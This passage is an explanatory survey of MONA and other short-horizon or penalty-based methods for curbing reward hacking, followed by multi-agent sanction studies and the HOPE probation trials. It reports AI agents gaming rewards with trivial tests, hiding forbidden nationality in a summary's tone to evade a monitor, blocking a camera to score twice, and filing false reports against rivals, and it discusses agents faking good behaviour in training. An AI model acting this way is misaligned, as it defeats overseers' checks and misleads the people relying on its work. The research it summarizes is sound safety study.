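MONA gives more protection when the reward for a harmful plan comes later. Suppose that disabling a sensor lowers the agent's reward by 1 at step 0 and raises it by 10 at step 2. With γ = 1, this is a net gain of 9 under ordinary training but a loss of 1 under one-step training. Even if the overseer doesn't know what the sensor is for, the agent learns to disable it only if the overseer rates that action more than 1 above the alternative.

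Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward included in its objective. In ordinary training, these paths run through all later states and rewards. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate state, its reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a future hack, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

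In a blog post that shares the paper's short title, *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. One is the reward, when a person sets it by judging which actions look useful for the future. The other is optimization, which finds by trial and error the actions that lead to reward later, whether or not anybody understands why they do. MONA keeps only the foresight that comes through the reward. For this to work, approval must depend on how good an action looks in advance, not on what it later causes.

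Good enough approval can make up for the missing steps. If approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to earn, the one-step agent acts optimally, as a planner with an exact terminal value does. If it equals what an expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But in both proofs, success means earning the original reward, so an overseer who computed approval from a faulty reward would lead the agent to the same hack as ordinary training.

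### Writing tests and programs

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the coding task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not instructed to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

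After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating in this way. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, each time with a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents' programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back. The paper shows these results as learning curves rather than final scores.

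Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed. This matters less for comparing the two methods, since both started from the same prompt.

Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, why the one-step agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner replied that one-step training gave the agent no incentive to move towards trivial tests, and that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

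The deterrence condition helps explain why a slight preference could be enough. One-step training cuts the gain from an easy test to about zero, so even a small difference in approval outweighs it. If the overseer has no preference, the result depends on the agent's habits before training.

MONA's agent could also cheat within a single step, and sometimes did so by writing a program with a special case for every test input. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Lindner thinks designers can detect and fix such tricks more easily than multi-step plans, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to deceive them.

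### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second task, the agent had to summarize a synthetic loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues made nationality always predict the right decision (accept if Welsh, reject if English), while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

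The ordinarily trained agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor rarely objected. The agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with the same details had very little disposable income.

To check whether nationality was driving the decisions, the researchers changed it on each application and left everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score barely changed and stayed close to the best possible without nationality. The MONA agent's accuracy was about 30 percentage points below a perfect score, and an agent could gain those points only by using the forbidden information. Each method had five runs.

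In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that training rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The monitor's score was the only approval in the loan task, and it made little difference, so the task provides limited evidence about approval and mainly supports cutting off later rewards.

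### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used longer episodes in a 4×4 grid. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 at every step, with a limit of 50 steps. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. The agent could score with both boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them. The second point outweighed the penalty for the extra steps, so this hack increased the total reward whenever the agent had time for it.

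Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's optimal behaviour at every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. Random noise in the approval made the agent worse at the task, and it then needed a longer horizon to perform well. With no approval, agents with short horizons failed the task but hacked less than those with very noisy approval. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could safely plan further ahead.

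They also trained small neural networks by trial and error, using a standard algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). The first two rows below show the final figures, as reported by Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The third row shows Heath's own best run with an overseer that learned from examples what to approve.

| Training | Pushes in one box | Blocks camera and hacks | Fails |
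|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% | not reported |

Heath took the first two rows from data DeepMind released, so those rows do not independently confirm the PPO result, but Heath reran the simpler version that computes the best behaviour directly.

MONA lost no performance on the intended task here, but it had an ideal overseer. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that was optimal under the true objective, which subtracts a point for a second box. An overseer with that information could have corrected the reward directly. The two language-model tasks are better evidence that MONA can work when the overseer doesn't notice the hack.

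### Approval learned from examples

Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

The best run never hacked, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails most of the time has little chance to show whether it would hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might become competent without hacking, or it might learn to hack.

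Another problem with this design is that someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier. MONA is most attractive when nobody can recognize the hack, and so nobody could label it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tried another kind of approval in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the reward for that decision as the approval. The hack returned even though they still trained the agent on one step, because the agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

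The horizon was as short as before, but the approval for the first step now reflected the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table gives the main drawback of each.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
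| Judges how useful the action is if the agent continues | Depends on the overseer's own judgement |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May learn that reward will be high without learning that a hack is the reason |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
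| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Same as ordinary training |

Their main experiments used the second construction. Heath used classifiers and left the two constructions that use a simulator to future work, so Heath's results don't show whether hacking increases steadily as approval depends more on outcomes, which the order of the list suggests.

This restriction is awkward for anyone trying to prevent delayed harm, because under MONA the overseer has to predict the damage. Waiting until step 10 is the surest way to learn whether an action causes damage then, but if the overseer set the approval by what happened, a successful hack that went unnoticed would also raise the approval.

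### What the overseer fails to foresee

A person who predicts where an action will lead can be misled by the prediction. Filan raised this objection with Lindner and credited it to Richard Ngo, who wrote an essay against short-sighted training in 2020. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes a book that will contain propaganda for AI. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects to like it or expects it to sell, and approves the first paragraph. The agent then learns a harmful long-run plan from one-step approval.

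Filan worked out that this goes wrong when the overseer correctly predicts that an action will lead to a high reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will disapprove. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could predict the reward without the method, but thought this less likely for a person who imagines the steps of a plan.

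Filan described a case where an overseer could easily make the mistake. Suppose the agent sets up a company or writes a program to pursue some goal. The overseer can see the goal and expect the company or program to achieve it, but can't tell what it will do along the way. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves on those grounds is in effect rewarding the outcome in advance. He said the team had no general answer for how to design approval that avoids this.

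The argument applies with more force to delayed harm than to reward hacking. MONA is safe when an overseer overlooks the later reward from a hack, because the agent never learns to pursue that reward. But if the overseer overlooks the later damage from an action that is rewarded now, the agent takes the action.

An overseer's limited foresight can also keep the agent from learning good plans. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game of the match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a mistake. An overseer who couldn't see its value would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this a poor example because the commentators came to see the point of the move fairly quickly. Some of the new openings that Go programs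 found are harder to judge and make sense only after about ten more moves.

Filan suggested an experiment to measure how much ability MONA gives up. Researchers could train a Go program using a strong amateur's estimate of each position as the approval signal, and see how far the program surpasses the amateur. In theory, the program should do at least as well as the amateur if training works perfectly. Lindner expected that MONA agents could go well beyond their overseers, because people can often recognize a good idea they would not have thought of.

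### Short-sighted training and short-sighted goals

MONA controls which rewards influence training, but it does not determine what the trained agent cares about. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, warns that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. A language model trained to predict one token at a time can still write a coherent paragraph, because it has learned from text by people who planned ahead.

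The essay illustrates the problem with a button. Pressing it gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and a reward of -10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press it. The essay treats refusal as a warning sign, even though refusing avoids the later loss, because an agent willing to give up reward now for more later might also behave well during training in order to get deployed.

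Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refuse. Suppose it believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does. If both press, the agent gets 1 and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9. If both refuse, it gets 0. It may refuse because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did.

Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has already passed that step will not press. The essay adds that any behaviour fits some short-sighted goal (an agent could want, at each moment, not to press the button). So knowing that an agent is short-sighted doesn't establish that it is safe.

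Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA might still reason within one step about its own goals and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. They argue, however, that one-step training never rewards it for doing so. In Camera Dropbox, they tested whether MONA could remove an existing long-run plan by starting with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch.

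That is good evidence that one-step training can undo a hack when the overseer's approval favours another action. It is weak evidence about agents that reason about their own future, since the network only had to learn moves on a small grid. If each step of a harmful plan earned as much approval as the alternative, one-step training would not discourage the plan.

Developers can also reintroduce a long horizon when they choose between trained agents. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that training on individual actions discourages an agent from cooperating with its later selves, while selecting among whole policies could favour such cooperation. For example, if a developer trains twenty agents with MONA and keeps the one with the best results after a year, the selection uses later rewards even though none of the training updates did.

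### The pressure to use longer feedback

Whenever agents learn to exploit a short-term measure, developers have a reason to score them on later results instead. A chatbot may flatter users to get good ratings, or a planning agent may write proposals that sound better than they are, and later results would reveal both problems. But a longer horizon can also reward manipulation, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

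Liang and colleagues have already proposed a correction of this kind. To address flattery, they show overseers a simulated outcome of the AI system's advice before the overseers rate it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work and warn that the approach could bring back multi-step hacks, as it did in the loan task. They would keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery separately, by giving overseers better tools for judging a single reply.

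Competition also pushes developers away from MONA. In the coding task, the MONA agent looked worse on the reward that the developer could measure, and only the researchers' held-back tests showed that it was better. A developer without such tests would have chosen the agent that cheated. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, a member of the team answered that ordinary training usually gets more of the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still rare. In early 2025, the team thought developers could still detect and correct most hacks, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time.

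Extending the horizon slightly may be harmless. In the same discussion, a team member recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes. The effects of extending it further are harder to predict. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that plans two steps ahead earns −91, because a path that looks better over two steps is worse over three.

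Developers could also leave the agent's horizon unchanged and train the overseer on later results. Readers of the post discussed a similar arrangement, in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions with advice from a stronger one. A team member objected that if training rewards the weaker model for completing the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer restrain it.

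## Penalties at every step in simulated groups of agents

MONA needs an overseer who can judge an action before its effects appear. When many agents act at once, an overseer may notice only their combined effect, such as an overloaded power grid, and must then work out which agents caused it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a supervisor program for such groups (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). Once harm appears, the program traces it to particular agents and reduces their rewards at every step for a set period.

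### Dividing the blame

At each step, every agent sends a record of what it observed, did and earned to a shared log. The supervisor uses a Granger test to check whether an earlier record helps to predict a later one, and if it does, draws an arrow from the earlier record to the later one. It then follows the arrows back from a harmful event to the actions that led to it. A chain of n arrows has a weight of 0.8ⁿ. An agent's responsibility for the event, written ρ, is the total weight of the chains that start with its actions, divided by the total weight of all the chains.

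Suppose agent A sets off a process that causes harm ten arrows later, and agent B's routine action is the last link before the harm. A's chain weighs 0.107 and B's weighs 0.8, so B gets 88% of the blame and A gets 12%. When harm is delayed, A should usually get more of the blame than B. One agent's actions can also predict another's without influencing them, as when both react to the same price but one reacts sooner.

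Elsewhere in the paper, Alqithami defines responsibility with the Shapley value from game theory. An agent's responsibility is the effect its joining the group has on whether the harm happens, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. If three agents each draw 40 units from a line that can carry 100, the line overloads only if all three draw from it, so each gets a third of the responsibility.

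Under both rules, the shares for one event add up to 1, so the penalty on each agent is weaker when many agents cause harm together. If 100 agents contribute equally, each receives 1% of the penalty but keeps all of its own gain.

### Setting off the alarm

The supervisor watches a number Z that describes the state of the group, such as the inequality of rewards or the length of a queue. At each step it updates a running total:

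S = max(0, previous S + Z − μ₀ − δ).

Here μ₀ is the normal level of Z, and δ is an allowance for noise. When S exceeds a threshold, the supervisor raises an alarm and resets S to zero. With μ₀ = 0.30, δ = 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5, a jump in Z to 0.42 adds 0.1 to S at each step and triggers the alarm at the sixth. A rise to 0.32 adds nothing to S, so it never triggers the alarm.

The supervisor also adjusts the threshold so that alarms occur at a chosen fraction of steps, 5% in the paper. The adjustment is meant to limit false alarms, but it counts true alarms too. If violations are frequent, the threshold rises and the detector becomes less sensitive to them.

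After an alarm, the supervisor adds up each agent's responsibility for the events of the last 25 steps. For the next 25 steps, it subtracts λ times that sum from the agent's reward. If an agent is penalized twice within 100 seconds, the supervisor installs a "policy patch", a small neural network that blocks actions that break the rule. If it detects possible collusion, it weakens the communication links between the agents. Penalizing behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a system to conceal it.

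### The smallest sufficient penalty

The paper's main theorem limits how often violations can occur in the long run. It uses five quantities:

- λ is the penalty per step for an agent that bears all the blame.
- H is the number of steps the penalty lasts.
- g is the most that a violating agent can expect to gain per step.
- α is the rate of false alarms.
- η is the ceiling on the fraction of steps with a violation.

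According to the theorem, if λH is greater than g, then

η = αH / (λH − g).

Solving for λ gives the smallest penalty that achieves a chosen ceiling:

λ = g/H + α/η.

With a gain of 4 per step, a penalty lasting 25 steps, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a ceiling of 10%, the smallest penalty is 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66 per step. Alqithami prints a different formula, (g + αH)/(Hη), which gives 2.1. That formula also divides g by η, which is an algebra error.

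Neither penalty would deter the agent. The theorem requires only that 25λ exceed g, but its proof assumes that an agent loses by violating the rule while the penalty is in force, which requires λ itself to exceed g. An agent that gains 4 per step and is penalized 0.66 is still 3.34 ahead at every step, even if it bears all the blame. To deter it, the penalty would have to be above 4, or above 400 if the blame were split equally among 100 agents.

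Even a penalty above 4 may be too small, because it starts only after the alarm. In the paper's simulations, the median delay between the start of an attack and its detection was 71 steps, although it is 9 in another passage. An agent gaining 4 per step collects 284 over 71 steps, and cancelling that gain in 25 steps would require a penalty of more than 11 per step. The theorem also bases the penalty on the event that triggered the alarm, so for those 25 steps the penalty is the same whether the agent stops or continues, and its only reason to stop is the prospect of another alarm.

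An agent that plans three steps ahead counts none of this unless the alarm is already close, however large λ is. The supervisor may also miss dormant harm altogether, because it tests each new record against only the eight most recent records that could have influenced that record. If nothing in the log connects an act to damage that appears much later, the supervisor can't trace the damage to the act.

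### The penalty had no measurable effect in the simulations

Alqithami tested the framework in two simple games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource, and a request near the maximum counts as a violation. In the other, agents contribute to a common fund, and giving less than a minimum counts as a violation. The groups had 10, 50 or 100 agents and played for 2,000 steps. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned hostile at step 200. The study covered 324 combinations of settings and 87,480 runs.

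The full framework led to fewer violations than PPO alone in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the group's total reward hardly changed. The effect became small in very large groups. With 500 agents, none of them hostile, violations fell by only 1.5%.

To find out which part of the framework was responsible, Alqithami ran versions with some parts removed. The table shows the violation rate in the resource game without hostile agents, averaged over 30 runs.

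| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Penalty only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Patch only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Full framework | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Framework without blame scores | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Fixed limit on every agent's actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty made no difference, and the patch accounts for the whole improvement. Alqithami nevertheless concludes that local penalties are enough. The results don't prove that a larger penalty would fail too. For 10 and 50 agents, the figures with and without the penalty are identical to three decimal places, which suggests that the penalty hardly affected training.

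In every row where agents learned, the game itself also subtracted 0.2 from an agent's reward for each greedy request. The penalty came at the same step as the request and always applied to the agent that made it. The agents still made greedy requests more than half the time. Either a greedy request gained an agent more than 0.2, or 2,000 steps were too few for the agents to learn to avoid such requests.

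The blame scores were accurate when the hostile agents stood out. With 10% of agents hostile, the agent ranked most responsible was a hostile one 97% of the time, excluding cases where the supervisor had no score. The scores also affected the result, because without them the supervisor had no agents to patch. But a fixed limit on every agent, which requires no scores, prevented all violations and produced the highest total reward at every group size. If a supervisor can recognize a greedy request when an agent makes it, blocking the request is simpler than working out later which agent to penalize.

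### Why the penalty is not potential-based shaping

Alqithami describes the penalty as a form of potential-based shaping and also argues that it makes harmful behaviour strictly worse than the alternatives. The two claims cannot both be true, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

The penalty does not have the form that the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell requires. An agent penalised 0.66 per step for 25 steps permanently loses 16.5 in reward, whereas a potential would restore the reward once the agent left the dangerous state. Because the loss is permanent, the penalty could deter harm if it were large enough. But the guarantee does not protect good behaviour here, and an agent that the supervisor wrongly blames may learn to avoid harmless actions.

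### Language-model agents that can punish one another

Several experiments have let agents built on language models impose the penalties themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public-goods game in which seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each agent did best by giving nothing.

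Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens, which they could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the member being punished or gave 1 to the member being rewarded.

These sanctions were large enough to outweigh the gain from contributing nothing. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. Rewards can also outweigh that gain if only contributors receive them, but then each of the other six has to spend three tokens.

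| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
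| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows show reasoning models. Most figures come from five runs, but those for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 tokens on average.

The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the sanctioning group, and their contributions fell towards zero. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined that group but contributed about the same amount whatever happened. The models also rarely punished. People had given 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88.

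Since agents chose their own group, the results don't show how much the sanctions changed their behaviour. A model inclined to cooperate may be more willing to join a group with sanctions. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) avoids this problem by running the same game with and without punishment. Four agents played ten rounds, and Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

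At every size, contributions in the last round were lower with punishment available than without it, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

This may be partly because the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. In the deterrence condition, this means that the chance of a charge was higher for the harmless action (contributing) than for the harmful one (free-riding), so a larger charge would only have encouraged free-riding. The largest model directed its punishment at low contributors, but its contributions did not rise either.

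Another possible explanation is that the agents were not told they could be punished. None of the prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision mentions punishment. If the agents in the punishment condition received the same prompts, they could learn about the threat only from their reduced earnings or from being asked to punish others. That would make the experiment a poor test of whether these models respond to a penalty they know about.

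Peer sanctions also depend on agents being willing to impose them. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the only penalty is the partner's refusal to cooperate later. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after a betrayal, so the betrayer faced no penalty. Reasoning models tended to take the immediate gain. For several of them, a brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds increased conditional cooperation, which suggests that their short horizon came partly from how they interpreted the task.

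### False reports

Agents may also use a penalty system against competitors that have done nothing wrong. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings: a social network with marketing agents, a contest between chatbots, and a fishery. An agent removed after a report earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Half the agents were well behaved, and the researchers had made the other half misbehave, either through instructions or by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the game.

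At first, any report led to the reported agent's removal. In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents trained on bad data filed many false reports, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as the others. In the fishery, agents trained on bad data mostly reported real offenders, probably because removing a competitor that overfishes leaves more fish. Agents told to win by any means filed false reports there too, and the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

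Ye and Steinhardt then compared ways of checking reports. Their most consistent design gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a small checking model confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the severity. An agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so it soon ignores a habitual false accuser unless others agree.

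This design came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misbehaving agent. A harsher design, which removes any agent whose report the checker rejects, did much better against some agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports. But in the chatbot contest with agents trained on bad data, it did worse than removing agents at random, because well-behaved agents sometimes made honest mistakes.

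Ye and Steinhardt measured the rates at which offenders and well-behaved agents were removed, which correspond to p and q in the deterrence condition. They did not measure whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The threat may be weak for an agent with a short planning horizon, and if removal takes effect only in the next round, it does not deter an agent that considers only the current round.

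## Frequent testing and immediate sanctions in two court programmes

Courts deal with a milder form of short-sightedness in offenders who care much more about today than about next year. Two American programmes, HOPE in Hawaii and 24/7 Sobriety in South Dakota, replaced the distant threat of a long sentence with frequent tests and a short jail stay right after a failed test. They are the fullest field evidence on whether a small, certain, immediate penalty changes how such people behave.

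### Present bias

Economists call this kind of impatience present bias. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, explain it with the example of a student, Alice. To pass a course, she must either do homework every week, which takes 1 unit of effort each time, or give a single presentation, which takes 3. She counts present effort in full and multiplies all future effort by β = 1/3.

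In the first week, presenting would take her 3 units of effort. Doing the homework now and presenting next week seems to take only 1 + 3/3 = 2, so she does the homework. A week later she makes the same comparison and puts the presentation off again. If the course lasts ten weeks, she spends 10 units of effort instead of 3.

β reduces everything after the present by the same proportion, unlike the discount factor γ. Alice therefore never plans to do all the homework. Waiting two weeks before presenting would seem to her a burden of 1 + (1 + 3)/3, or about 2.3, which is worse than waiting one week, so she always intends to present next week.

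A charge for postponing would have to exceed 1 if Alice paid it immediately, but 3 if the teacher collected it at the end of the course. The charge could also make her drop out. Albers and Kraft suppose that passing is worth 6 to her, but that she values it at only 2 while it is still in the future. That is just enough for her to follow the homework plan but too little for her to present immediately. With the charge, she would quit unless passing were worth at least 9.

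### Why a small penalty can do better than a ban

Albers and Kraft compare penalties with bans by the reward each requires to keep a present-biased person working until a project is finished. The best set of penalties never requires a larger reward than the best set of bans, because a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban. They also prove that the best set of bans never requires more than 1/β times the reward needed with the best set of penalties, which is three times for Alice's β.

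An example based on procrastination shows that the limit can be approached. A project consists of many tiny steps, and at each one the worker can turn off onto a shortcut, which takes no effort to enter but 3 units of effort one step later. With β = 1/3, the shortcut seems to take 1 unit, slightly less than taking another tiny step first and turning off afterwards. Once she has entered it, she counts the full 3 units and gives up unless the reward is at least 9. Banning shortcuts does not help, because she then has to face the long route, and no choice of bans brings the required reward below 9.

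A tiny fee for entering the shortcut brings it down to just over 3. The fee counts in full today but only a third as much tomorrow, so at each step the worker stays on the long route and plans to take the shortcut at the next one, until she reaches the end. The long route costs her about 18 in total, far more than the reward, so a penalty can be efficient for the designer and still leave the person it steers worse off.

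Albers and Kraft show that penalties placed only on departures from a chosen path work almost as well as any others. Their worker never pays the fee, so the threat alone can be enough. However, she knows every fee and cannot escape one. A court has to detect the violation first, and its threat has to satisfy the deterrence condition even though tests sometimes miss violations.

### HOPE probation in Hawaii

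Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations pass until there were too many, and then a judge sent the person to prison, sometimes for years. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, began an alternative called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) with about three dozen probationers, most of them drug users. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) describe how it worked in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*.

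The programme began with Alm warning probationers in open court that anyone who failed a drug test would be arrested on the spot, and that police would come for anyone who missed one. He named things they might miss while in jail, such as a shift at work or a daughter's graduation.

New participants took about six random drug tests a month, compared with one scheduled test under ordinary probation. They phoned a hotline to learn whether they had to come in. Officers reported each violation on a two-page form, and judges held most hearings within 72 hours. The hearings took less than seven minutes on average. A first violation usually led to a few days in jail, and later ones to longer stays. The court ordered drug treatment only for people who kept failing.

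A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this might work. Suppose a person gives each day in jail a weight of 1 before discounting, and β is again 1/3. A 10% chance of 60 days in jail next year then has a weight of 0.1 × 60/3 = 2. Three certain days starting now have a weight of 3, although they involve half as much jail time on average.

Hawken and Kleiman tested the programme in a randomised trial that began in October 2007. They assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and followed both groups for a year. The HOPE figures include 22 people who never came to the warning hearing.

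| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments missed (average per person) | 9% | 23% |
| Drug tests failed (average per person) | 13% | 46% |
| People arrested again | 21% | 47% |
| People whose probation a judge revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Days of incarceration imposed (average) | 138 | 267 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The fall in failed tests is especially convincing because ordinary probationers knew in advance when they would be tested.

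Hawken and Kleiman report that in an earlier pilot without random assignment, 52% of participants had no violation in their first year, and that about a third of those who had a first, second or third violation did not have another. Judges at first varied the jail term for a first violation, and longer terms did not improve compliance. This supports the idea that certainty matters more than severity, although the judges did not assign the terms at random.

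### The same programme in four other places

The Hawaii results led to many similar programmes. *Project HOPE* (2016), an essay in a criminology journal, cites a count of at least 160 in the United States alone. The federal government paid for a larger trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and the first results appeared in the same issue of the journal. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) found no general reduction in arrests, only a fall in drug-related arrests at one site.

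*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018), the final report, covers 743 people on HOPE and 761 on ordinary probation. Police rearrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the ordinary probation group. With groups this size, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 percentage points either way, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit but not with anything like the 26-point drop in Hawaii. Courts revoked probation for 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of the ordinary probation group, and convicted 28% and 26%, respectively, of a new offence.

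The programme did change behaviour that officers checked directly. Fewer HOPE participants missed a visit to their probation officer (30% against 44%) or failed to pay fines and fees (11% against 18%). They also did better on saliva tests that the researchers gave to both groups at follow-up interviews, but only about a third of the participants completed those interviews. The probation offices' drug-test records are harder to interpret, because HOPE participants took more than five times as many tests and so had more chances to fail.

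HOPE also led to more time in jail, an average of 47 days compared with 33 under ordinary probation. In Hawaii, Hawken and Kleiman had estimated that lower incarceration saved over $6,000 per participant per year, several times the programme's extra cost. In the four counties, the average two-year cost was $14,735 per person under HOPE and $11,413 under ordinary probation.

Later evidence from Hawaii also weakened the original result. According to Lattimore and colleagues, a 76-month follow-up of the trial by Hawken and others found that 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the control group had faced a new charge, a difference that was not statistically significant. Revocations were still much lower under HOPE, at 13% compared with 27% in the control group. A separate randomised trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime.

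### Competing explanations

Alm argues that the four counties tested only part of his programme. He says that in Hawaii the sanctions supported a strong form of rehabilitation, in which officers assessed each person's risks and needs and used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's description of the programme did not include this rehabilitation, and that at least two of the counties already followed similar principles.

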